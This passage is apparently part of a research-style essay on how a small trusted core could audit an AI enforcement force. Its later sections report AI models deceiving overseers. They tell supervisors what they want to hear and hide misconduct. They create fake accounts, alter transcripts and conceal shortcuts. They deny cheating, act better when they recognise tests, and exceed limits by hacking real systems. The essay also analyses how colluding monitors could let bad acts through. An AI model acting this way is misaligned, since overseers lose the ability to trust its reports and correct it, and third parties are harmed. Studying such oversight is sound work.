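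Supervisors could write down their own decision before seeing the enforcer's. This would take longer, and the enforcer would still have chosen much of the evidence in the file. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most experiments on overseeing AI use artificial checking tasks and that much of the other research is theoretical, so it is uncertain how well this method would work.

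### Planted test cases

Airports in many countries test their baggage screeners by adding fake guns and bombs to X-ray images of real bags. Screeners who spot a fake learn immediately that it was a test, and those whose monthly scores are too low have to retrain.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such tests also make people better at finding real targets. Students looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained one. The researchers added 50 displays and told the students how they had done on each of these. For about half of the students, every added display contained a T and was mixed in with the others. The rest got the added displays as a block halfway through, and only half of those contained a T. Both groups found more of the real Ts than they did without the added displays, and they hardly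 ever reported a T that wasn't there. Further experiments suggested that the added displays worked by making targets seem more common, not through the feedback alone.

The improvement was mostly limited to targets like the planted ones. When students searched for both Ts and Os, planting more of one letter mainly helped them find that letter. The core could plant copies of errors it had already found, such as mistaken identities, but this might do little to help reviewers catch a kind of mistake nobody had thought of.

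Other results are less encouraging. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, though they also increased false alarms. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared planting cases with having two people read every image, keeping the workload the same. In their more realistic experiment, planted cases increased both correct detections and false alarms. They found no convincing evidence that people had become better at telling targets from non-targets, and advised against a hospital trial.

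Planted cases also use up reviews. If one in six of the core's 1,000 daily reviews were a test, as in Becker's experiment, only about 833 would cover real decisions. Sensitivity would have to rise from 70% to 84% to catch as many real errors as before. The core should also be careful about what feedback it gives. Caruso and colleagues found that the low-prevalence effect was larger when people learned after every case whether they had been right, probably because they kept hearing that there had been nothing to find.

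### A company that doubled its output

These experiments all give people a fixed amount of work, but in a real organisation the work can grow faster than the number of reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The study measured output in pull requests, proposed code changes that a colleague can review before they take effect.

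By April 2026, each active developer was producing 2.09 times as many changes as before the order, and the company labelled about 90% of changes as written by AI. Total changes had roughly tripled while the number of reviewers had grown by half, so there were about twice as many changes per reviewer. The company kept up mainly by having AI do more of the reviewing.

| Share of all changes | Before | After |
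|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed automatically | 19% | 84% |

Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before. This is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, and it suggests that some of the earlier human reviewing may have been unnecessary. The people who still reviewed code wrote about 9% more comments on AI-written changes than on other changes of similar size and spent about 20% longer on them, so at least some of them were still paying attention.

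But developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem and decides that undoing the change is the best remedy. He and colleagues acknowledge that reverts can miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. A flat revert rate also hides growth in the number of mistakes. If a company makes twice as many changes and reverts the same share, it has twice as many reverts to deal with.

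Reversals would be an even worse measure for an AI force. A customer whose software crashes can complain to a company that wants to fix it, but someone an enforcer wrongly detains may have nobody to complain to. Michigan's unemployment agency withdrew most of its computer's fraud findings only years later. Successful subversion might produce no reversals, because nobody would have noticed it. If the leader doubled the number of decisions and reversals did not increase, he could easily conclude that he needed less checking, when in fact his supervisors had stopped finding problems.

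### How many machines one operator can supervise

A driverless car or a drone may need a person's help only occasionally. How many machines one operator can handle depends mainly on how long each can run alone and how long the operator takes to understand the situation and help. If each machine runs alone for 29 minutes and then needs one minute of help, the operator can handle at most 30 machines.

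In practice, the limit is lower because requests can overlap. If they come at random, the operator will already be busy for nearly half the requests from a group of 15 machines, and for about 13% of those from a group of five. A delay might not matter for a car that can stop at the roadside, but a drone that is low on fuel or under fire can't always wait. A power cut or a riot can also make every machine need help at once. The number of machines an operator can supervise on a quiet night may therefore be too many in a crisis.

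If a core of fifty supervisors worked around the clock in eight-hour shifts, at most 17 would be on duty at once. They could look after about 500 machines at 30 each, or about 250 at 15 each. If they had to approve every use of force as well as answer requests, they could manage far fewer.

These ratios assume that a machine will signal its operator when it needs help. A drone that has mistaken a farmer for a fighter, or that is working against its supervisors, won't send that signal. An operator who can help 30 machines may be able to watch only one or two closely enough to notice such a problem, so a high ratio is not evidence of close supervision.

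### Requiring two people to agree

The European Union's AI Act has a rule for remote biometric identification, in which an AI system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it, according to the text reproduced by Bluenote Logic, a seller of compliance software.

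The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, and these are the uses closest to the work of AI enforcers. It also excludes systems that the European Commission does not count as remote, such as a camera at a stadium entrance that people have to step in front of to get in, or a system that only confirms that someone is who they claim to be.

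The Act's requirements for these systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest, so the two-person rule may not yet be binding.

A second review raises sensitivity from 70% to 91% only if the two reviewers err independently, and people often miss the same things. Chen and Howe cite earlier work in which a second searcher tended to miss what the first had missed, though Becker and colleagues describe the evidence on double reading as mixed. If half of each reviewer's misses were cases that everyone would miss, the pair would catch only about 82%.

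Face matching may have its own version of the low-prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues mention a study in which people missed more mismatched faces when mismatches were rare, but only if they learned after each pair whether they had been right. The core might therefore cause its face-checkers to miss more mismatches by constantly telling them that the system had been correct.

The rule would also halve the number of decisions that the core could thoroughly review, to 500 a day for fifty supervisors working in pairs. Even with 91% sensitivity, the pairs would catch about 0.46 errors a day in a random sample, compared with 0.7 if the supervisors worked separately. Double checks therefore make sense for decisions that could kill someone or bring down the leader, but not for finding as many ordinary errors as possible.

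### Measuring a core's real capacity

The best model for a test is the mammogram study. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use their method routinely to see how many cancers their radiologists miss. Researchers could test a core in a similar way without a real AI force. They could give trained reviewers invented files to check over several weeks, slip in decisions they knew were wrong, and count how many the reviewers stopped. They would also have to count the good decisions stopped by mistake, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error.

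About 80 planted errors would be enough to estimate the share of errors that reviewers catch to within ten percentage points. If fifty reviewers did 1,000 reviews a day between them and one real decision in 1,000 was wrong, planting one error a day would take nearly three months. Planting ten a day would take just over a week, but errors would be about 11 times as common, which might make the reviewers unusually alert, so the faster test would probably overestimate the share they normally catch.

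The test should include reviews lasting from 14 seconds to 24 minutes, and compare reviewers' performance at the start and end of a shift. Some reviewers should see the enforcer's decision first and others only after writing down their own. Suppose that reviewers recognised 70% of bad decisions in 24 minutes and 40% in six minutes. At the faster pace, each could review 80 decisions a day instead of 20 and would catch more than twice as many errors, but a decision to kill would still warrant the full 24 minutes.

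The result would apply only to the kinds of error the researchers planted. People who plant errors know what makes each decision wrong and may accidentally leave clues. An AI trying to subvert its supervisors would try to avoid leaving such clues, so the core would probably catch a smaller share of its bad decisions than of the planted ones.

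## Whether AI checkers extend the core or fail together

Fifty supervisors cannot thoroughly read many more than 1,000 decisions a day, so to check more, the core has to use AI monitors. The supervisors then see only the decisions a monitor passes on. If the monitor misses 10% of errors, ten of the day's 100 will probably never reach a person. A second monitor could catch most of those ten, or it could miss the same ones.

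### A weak monitor or a strong one

The core could monitor the enforcers with a weaker model, which it trusts because the model seems too limited to plot against anyone. Or it could use a stronger model, which understands the enforcers' work better but might be as disloyal as they are. Suppose the weak monitor misses 30% of the enforcers' deliberate bad acts, while the strong one misses 5% if it is loyal and all of them if it is on the enforcers' side. On average, the strong monitor misses fewer as long as the chance that it is disloyal is below about 26%. But the average is a poor guide here, because the strong monitor would fail completely in the case the leader fears most.

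A weak monitor also has trouble judging work that is better than its own. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used some models to mark other models' answers. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge can't recognise the right answer to a question it gets wrong. A weak monitor watching cleverer enforcers might therefore take up the supervisors' time by flagging good decisions that it didn't understand.

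The core could run both monitors and have people review every decision that either one flags. It would then miss at most 30% of the bad acts, however disloyal the strong monitor was, and only 1.5% if both were honest and their misses were unrelated. A disloyal monitor could still waste reviews by flagging hundreds of harmless decisions. Giving each monitor a fixed share of the 1,000 reviews would limit this, but the honest one could then use only its own share.

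### What a second monitor adds

Let p1 and p2 be the shares of bad decisions that two monitors miss, and ρ the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two checkers err on the same case:

p1p2 + ρ√(p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2))

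If each monitor misses 10% of errors and the misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of errors. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, both miss 1% + 0.5 × 9% = 5.5%. Between five and six of the day's 100 errors would then get past both monitors, compared with one error if the misses were independent.

The formula covers only pairs, and monitors beyond the second may add almost nothing. Suppose every monitor misses the same 5.3% or so of bad decisions, and each independently misses 5% of the rest. Each then misses 10% overall, and the misses of any two have a correlation of 0.5.

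| Monitors | All miss, if independent | All miss, with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.3% |

These figures are for honest errors. Enforcers that knew about the blind spot could confine every bad act to it, and five monitors would then catch no more than one monitor would.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

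Kim and colleagues measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models tested on about 14,000 questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had guessed among the wrong answers. Among 349 models tested on about 12,000 questions, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing. Models from the same company shared more wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

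Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models, after allowing for the fact that accurate models agree more often. They also had nine models judge 39 others on open questions without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, from Alibaba's Qwen family, marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger model from Meta as 67%. When the same questions had multiple-choice answers, the small Qwen model got 41% right and Meta's model got 51%.

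More accurate monitors can still be better for the core, even as they grow more similar. If two monitors each miss 10% of cases and their misses have a correlation of 0.3, they both miss the same 3.7% of cases. If each misses 2% and the correlation is 0.8, they both miss the same 1.6%. Gorbett and colleagues likewise found that accuracy mattered more than independence when they compared two ways of getting verdicts from 15 models on whether claims were true. One used the models' own yes-or-no answers, and the other used simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. The classifiers' errors were at least as correlated, but the classifiers made fewer of them, so they accepted fewer false claims in common.

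Large panels of AI judges have done badly. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, mostly on whether the second followed from the first. A judgment counted as wrong if it disagreed with most of 100 human readers. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs; if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such pair would be expected. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. A panel of k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ is worth about k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. The correlation here was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than 2.6. People themselves disagree on some of the pairs, but Kohli estimates that difficulty explains only a small part of the shortfall.

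Majority voting makes shared failures among AI checkers worse than they have to be. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that the majority's answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, though, at least one model was right. Instead of letting its monitors vote, a core can send a person any decision that at least one monitor flags, so that it misses only the cases that every monitor misses.

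Adding a second monitor also produces more false alarms. If one monitor wrongly flags 1% of good decisions, it produces about 1,000 false alarms a day, which is the whole human audit budget. A second monitor with unrelated false alarms would nearly double that. Ideally, the two would miss different bad decisions and raise the same false alarms, but it's hard to see why any two models would differ only in what they miss.

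Exam questions are very different from arrests, but studies closer to a monitor's work found similar results. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) found correlated errors among models from different companies when they judged the actions of AI agents. A core would also have to check predictions, such as whether someone will organise a strike. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. None of these studies used secret police files, so the correlation among a core's AI checkers could be higher or lower.

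### When a supervisor gains by keeping quiet

All of this can happen among monitors that are trying to catch bad decisions. A colluding monitor instead recognises a bad decision and lets it through. Economists have studied collusion by human monitors since the 1980s. The best-known model is Jean Tirole's, which he set out in a working paper, *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), and published in 1986.

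In the model, a principal hires a supervisor to watch an agent. In Tirole's example, the agent is a worker who makes parts, some of which are faulty. Without a supervisor, the principal can base pay only on how many parts arrive. The supervisor inspects a sample and reports how many are faulty. If he earns a fixed wage and nobody can pay him secretly, he has no reason to lie. The principal can then cut the worker's pay when the sample is bad, just as if he had inspected it himself.

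Secret payments change this, because the worker can give the supervisor part of what he would have lost in return for leaving some of the faulty parts out of the report, and both are better off. In this example the reports become worthless, and the principal would do better not to hire a supervisor. Tirole notes that this result is extreme. If the principal later learns something else about the quality of the parts, he can make the supervisor's pay depend on that.

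Preventing the deal is expensive. Suppose a bad report costs the worker a $100 bonus. The worker would pay up to $100 for silence, so the principal has to offer the supervisor at least $100 for each bad report, which uses up the money saved on the bonus. If bribery is awkward and only half of a bribe's value reaches the supervisor, $50 is enough. The principal could also make silence worth less by cutting the bonus to $40, but the worker would then have less reason to make good parts. Tirole concludes that collusion limits the incentives an organisation can use and pushes it towards impersonal rules.

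In Tirole's terms, the leader of a core is the principal, the monitor is the supervisor and the enforcers are the agent. An AI monitor has no use for a bribe, but it may collude without one. If it wants to protect the same political party as the enforcers, the core would have to offer it something it valued more than their success. That might be possible when the enforcers spare one prisoner, but it is much less likely when they are about to take over the country. The threat of punishment also fails in that case. Tirole's supervisor on a fixed wage is a better example for the core to follow. A monitor with no lasting goals would gain nothing from silence, which is another argument for using the weaker model.

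A supervisor can also take a payment to stop monitoring, which leaves no evidence to hide afterwards. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to this case and finds that the principal can ignore the danger if monitoring is cheap and likely to turn something up. AI monitoring is cheap, but if a monitor skimmed certain files on purpose, the core would find only a missed case, which looks the same as an honest mistake.

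### Prices that rose without an agreement

Unlike Tirole's supervisor and worker, computer programs have learned to cooperate against a third party without making a deal. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two simple learning programs repeatedly set prices in a simulated market. The programs could see the previous round's prices but could not send messages. By trial and error, they learned to charge high prices that brought them 70% to 90% of the extra profit a monopoly would have made. If one cut its price, the other cut its own for a while, and then both gradually raised their prices again.

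Learning this took 850,000 rounds on average in a typical setting. Most of the extra profit disappeared when the programs could not remember earlier prices or gave little weight to later profits. With three or four sellers, the extra profit fell but remained substantial.

Later research has found this behaviour both easier to produce and easier to disrupt. Language models don't need the long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told pricing agents in plain language to seek long-term profit, and the agents quickly reached high prices although nobody had suggested that they cooperate. Small changes in the instructions affected how high the prices went. When the researchers inserted reasoning about avoiding price wars into an agent's notes, it charged more, so this reasoning was at least partly responsible for the high prices.

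However, *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) reports that results like those of Calvano and colleagues depend on the programs' settings and on whether the sellers use the same program. In the market it studied, where the cheapest seller won every customer, most standard learning programs ended up close to the competitive price. Language models kept prices high when they saw their rival's past prices and set a new price every round, but drifted towards competition when they saw only summaries and revised their plans every 25 rounds.

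*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that differences between the agents usually weaken collusion, but a difference in model size can strengthen it, because the larger model sets a high price and the smaller one follows. A simple instruction not to collude lowered prices almost to cost.

Sellers profit directly from high prices, but a monitor gains from staying silent only if something rewards it for doing so. A careless core could accidentally create that reward by retraining the monitor after every false alarm and the enforcers after every confirmed one. Both would then benefit from fewer flags, and over millions of decisions they might learn to keep flags rare without communicating. None of these experiments included a monitor, so they show only that AI systems can learn this kind of cooperation. The finding that a large model led a small one is worrying for a core that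 plans to have a weak monitor watch strong enforcers.

### What the remedies ask of a small core

Buying the monitor and the enforcers from different companies seems to do little against honest errors. Gorbett and colleagues found that the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method of reading the models it rose slightly. That share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a buyer would learn much more by testing a pair than by checking which companies made the models. Kim and colleagues even found one model from Google and one from the company Writer that gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

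Using different types of checker may not prevent shared failures either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of another kind of automated judge. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that groups of models chosen for their diversity gave the same wrong answer only slightly less often than other equally capable groups, and the difference could be due to chance.

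A second supplier would probably help more against collusion. If one developer has planted a hidden loyalty in its enforcers, a rival's monitor is unlikely to share it, unless the rival trained its model on the first one's output. But maintaining a second system would be a heavy burden on a small core. If five of the fifty members maintain one monitor and a second, unrelated one needs five more, the core can do only 800 reviews a day instead of 900. The leader would also have five more engineers who could betray him and, if he rents the system from abroad, another government that could switch it off.

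An easier option is for the core to hide from the monitor which enforcer made each decision, and to hide the monitor's verdicts from the enforcers. The pricing experiments suggest that this should make it harder for the systems to learn to cooperate, because each needs to see how the other responds. It would not stop systems that already shared a goal. It would also make the monitor less effective, because it could not detect, for example, that one enforcer had released six members of the same party in a week. Whoever kept the two sets of records apart would still be able to read both.

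If the monitor is rewarded for reporting, people need to confirm its reports, because it could otherwise earn rewards by inventing suspicions. Each suspicion would take a supervisor 24 minutes to check. An ordinary company can bring in outside auditors, which Tirole says is appealing because people who work together for years find it easier to cover for one another. The core has few outsiders it could trust, but it could replace its monitor every week. This would break up any cooperation the systems had learned, but would do little about a shared loyalty if every replacement was closely related to the last.

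### How independent is independent enough

The answer depends on how much the enforcers stand to gain. If a bad act would gain them nine times what they could lose, the core needs a 90% chance of catching it to deter them. If two people review every flagged act and together recognise 91% of the bad ones, the monitors must flag 98.9% of bad acts, so they can jointly miss no more than 1.1%. Two monitors that each miss 10% would meet that limit only if the correlation between their misses were about 0.01, far below anything in these studies. Two that each miss 2% could meet it with a correlation of 0.5. The core would therefore do better with more accurate monitors than with more varied ones, if the monitors were honest.

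Agreement between the monitors can't show that they meet the limit, because both may be wrong. Gorbett and colleagues prove that verdicts alone can't fully distinguish shared errors from correct agreement. Asking each model to judge a claim and its opposite separately reveals some shared errors. If two models both accept that 61 is less than 72 and, when asked separately, that it is more, they have accepted the same false claim. In the study's three harder sets of questions, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but this check could prove only 2% to 11% false. It can't detect a shared error when both monitors accept a false claim and reject its opposite.

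Reviewing unflagged decisions at random would be a very slow way to find errors that all the monitors missed. If the monitors jointly missed ten of each day's 100 errors, supervisors who reviewed 100 unflagged decisions a day and recognized 70% of the errors they reviewed would need about 14 months for a 95% chance of finding one.

The core would do better to test the monitors on decisions it already knows are bad. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a proposal for having several AI systems approve actions jointly, would estimate the correlation between the checkers' errors from past cases that people have settled and from deliberate attempts to fool the checkers. Without such evidence, it treats models from the same family as if they might always fail together. To show with 95% confidence that two monitors both miss less than 1.1% of bad decisions, the core would need to test them on about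 270 such decisions and find none that both missed. A pair that only just met the limit would fail that test 95% of the time, so a fair test might need thousands of decisions. Monitors could read them in minutes, but people would first have to confirm that each decision was bad.

A hostile AI would choose bad decisions that even thousands of ordinary mistakes would not represent, so some of the test cases should come from a capable attacker who has studied both monitors and looks for what they both miss. To test for favouritism, the core could show a monitor the same bad decision several times, attributed to a closely related model, an unrelated model or a person, and see whether it flagged some versions less often. A monitor that could tell tests from real cases might pass this test and still protect the enforcers in a real case.

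## Whether the AI would mislead or disobey its supervisors

When an AI enforcer detains someone, it also writes the file explaining why, and a supervisor has 24 minutes to decide whether to believe it. The file may be misleading because the enforcer wrote what it expected the core to like, left something out, or was working for someone else. The enforcer could also refuse to make the arrest and give its reasons, in which case the file would be accurate but the leader would not get the arrest he wanted.

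| What the AI does | Example | Effect on an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Tells supervisors what they want to hear | The leader suspects a trade union, and the files make its members look more dangerous than they are | Reviewers who share the suspicion approve bad decisions |
| Hides misconduct | An enforcer searches a house against orders and leaves this out of its report | Reviewers recognise fewer bad decisions, so errors look rarer than they are |
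| Secretly serves someone else | An enforcer obeys the leader for a year, until his rival gives it an order | Reviewers find nothing, because the AI has not yet done anything wrong |
| Openly refuses on principle | An enforcer declines to fire on a peaceful crowd and explains why | Supervisors learn of it at once, without using any reviews |

An AI can mislead its supervisors without planning to, by telling them what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. If supervisors approve the files that agree with them and send back the rest, retraining the AI on their verdicts will reward agreement. *Updates on AISI's work* lists research by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. One study from April 2026 found that the wording of a user's message affects how sycophantic a model is. A supervisor who writes that a man is surely dangerous may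 therefore get a more damning file than one who asks whether he is.

If the enforcers hid their misconduct, the core would underestimate how many bad decisions they make. Suppose they make 100 bad decisions a day and conceal half of them, and reviewers recognise 70% of the open ones but only 10% of the concealed ones. Reviewers who check a random 1% of all decisions would then find an average of 0.4 bad ones a day, compared with 0.7 if none were concealed. If they still believed that they recognised 70% of bad decisions, they would estimate the daily total at about 57 instead of 100.

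### Four incidents without concealment

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models had to retrieve a piece of data from a fictional target. They were told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had given it to them. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them. One of the 15 systems leaked its login details, which the model used to get into a company's database.

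Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned task. It blamed biased reasoning and the models' recklessness in pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. In the reasoning it wrote as it worked, Mythos 5 kept describing the internet as a simulation. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its steps.

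The researchers also reran parts of the incident with changes, as a core could do with saved copies of its enforcers. The model stopped immediately in 90% of reruns if it had just read a reminder of which systems were off limits, but in only 40% if it had taken three more steps since the reminder. An enforcer might similarly accept an order to stay out of hospitals and disregard it a few steps later, without wanting to betray the leader.

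The model acknowledged possible real harm more often when it was told that its operators would not see the answer (27% of answers, compared with 13% ordinarily). When the researchers asked why it was continuing despite the possible harm, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. Anthropic does not consider the effect of privacy large, but the effect is a sign that the model was telling its supervisors what they wanted to hear.

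In July, Anthropic reported that the models in these incidents attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on the models' statements. A supervisor who read an enforcer's explanation for a wrongful arrest could easily make the same mistake of relying on that explanation alone.

The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to carry out an attack, and its released models have safeguards that these tests lacked. This should reassure a core of trusted supervisors only a little, because their enforcers would routinely be asked to coerce people.

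Finding the incidents also required AI. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records and missed one of the four incidents because it left out some records it should have included. The second search covered about 481 million records, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. A trusted core that reviewed 1,000 records a day would need about 25 years to get through the flagged ones.

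### Fake accounts and ignored warnings

A separate incident at AISI did involve deception. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes deliberately permissive tests, with some safety filters switched off and internet access allowed. On 28 July 2026 the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), it then reviewed 122 runs of one hacking challenge and found that in ten of them an AI agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs.

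In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The attempt failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that it caused no real-world harm. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty". The model was deceiving a stranger to complete the task its testers had given it, which a ruthless leader might even welcome. But an enforcer that invents people to deceive a stranger might do the same to a supervisor.

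Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident in a simulation. They gave the model a summary of its earlier work and added up to 16 clarifications, which indicated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 reruns, although when asked separately it usually acknowledged that an attack would harm a real person. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in three of 25 reruns. With so few reruns, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. A user would also normally give such an instruction directly, not through a summary.

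Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, they said that attacking would cause real harm. The gap between their answers and their actions was smaller, and in some models nearly disappeared, when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. An enforcer might likewise answer questions about its rules correctly and then break those rules during a long task, so questioning it would be a poor way to predict its behaviour.

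Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how often they would attack someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. When Mythos 5 and two other models did not attack, their reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles rather than harm or the limits of the task. Models like these could misbehave more often as they get better at overcoming obstacles. The results for GPT-6 Astra are hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it stated that the results of its actions were made up.

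### What the AI leaves out

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The cleaner-looking reasoning did not mean the model was taking fewer shortcuts. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. In separate tests, Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

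A core that punished its enforcers whenever they admitted a mistake could cause the same problem. The core would probably find this hard to avoid, because admitted mistakes are the only ones it can easily punish.

Models may also deny what they have done. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in an AISI study cheated on hacking tasks and that most would not admit it when asked. In July 2026, Anthropic published case studies of misconduct by several developers' models, including falsified labels in AI monitoring. Falsified labels are particularly relevant to a core, because it would read mostly the decisions that its monitor had labelled suspicious.

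Detailed records help only if the AI can't change them. After OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face in July, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied what the model's agents had done. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that METR found the agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, because they wrongly believed a scorer would read them. METR described the changes as small but could not rule out that it had missed more skilful ones. If enforcers altered the same share of their records, about 70 of the core's 1,000 daily reviews would start from a partly false file.

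The same incident also suggests that reading an AI's reasoning can be very useful to the core, even though the AI sometimes leaves things out. According to OpenAI, the monitoring system it uses for its released models would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but the system was not running.

An AI can also mislead a monitor without hiding anything. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that the targets were simulated. It caught the other incidents it was tested on, and separate monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. A human reviewer who read the enforcer's account before looking at the evidence could be misled in the same way.

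### When the AI recognises a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment.

A model that recognises a test can look better behaved than it is. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes how an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests. It had become better at recognising the tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers partly suppressed this awareness inside the model, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases.

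This makes it hard to tell whether newer models have really improved. In AISI's 100 simulated challenges, Claude Opus 5 attempted to deliver malicious code in 1% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, far below Mythos 5's 60%. But the possibility of an alignment test came up in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs, and it came up much more often with the newer Claude models. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot say with confidence whether the newer models are better behaved or better at recognising tests. Anthropic had suggested in September that changes in training had reduced biased reasoning, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the two organisations as disagreeing about the cause. The results also depend heavily on the test. In Anthropic's recreation of its own incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took harmful actions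 about 30% of the time.

An enforcer may behave better in the decisions the core checks than in the ones it doesn't. Suppose an enforcer recognises 90% of checks and behaves well in all of those, but misbehaves in 0.1% of its other decisions. Only 0.01% of the checked decisions would then be bad. Reviewers who catch 70% of the bad decisions they review would need about 42,800 reviews, or 43 days' work, for a 95% chance of finding one. If the enforcer never recognised a check, they would need 4,279. Meanwhile, about 99 unchecked decisions would be bad every day.

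This applies to planted cases, reruns, trial periods and any other review the AI can see coming. It doesn't apply if supervisors pick real decisions at random after the enforcers have acted, because the AI must decide what to do before anyone has chosen which decisions to review. If the choice isn't truly random, though, the AI might learn which kinds of case supervisors tend to pick.

An AI can also mistake reality for a test, as Mythos 5 apparently did. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI found signs in 0.76% of its internal traffic that a model thought it was in a simulation. At that rate, a force that makes 100,000 decisions a day would make about 760 of them while reasoning that the people involved might not be real. Some of these decisions might still be correct, but an enforcer that thinks a crowd is simulated has less reason to avoid shooting.

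### Looking inside the model

Supervisors would depend less on what an AI writes if they could read what it computes. A language model computes with long lists of numbers, called activations, and interpretability researchers try to find out what these mean. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one AI model to describe activations in ordinary words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. The reconstruction can be good only if the description contains much of the information in the activations.

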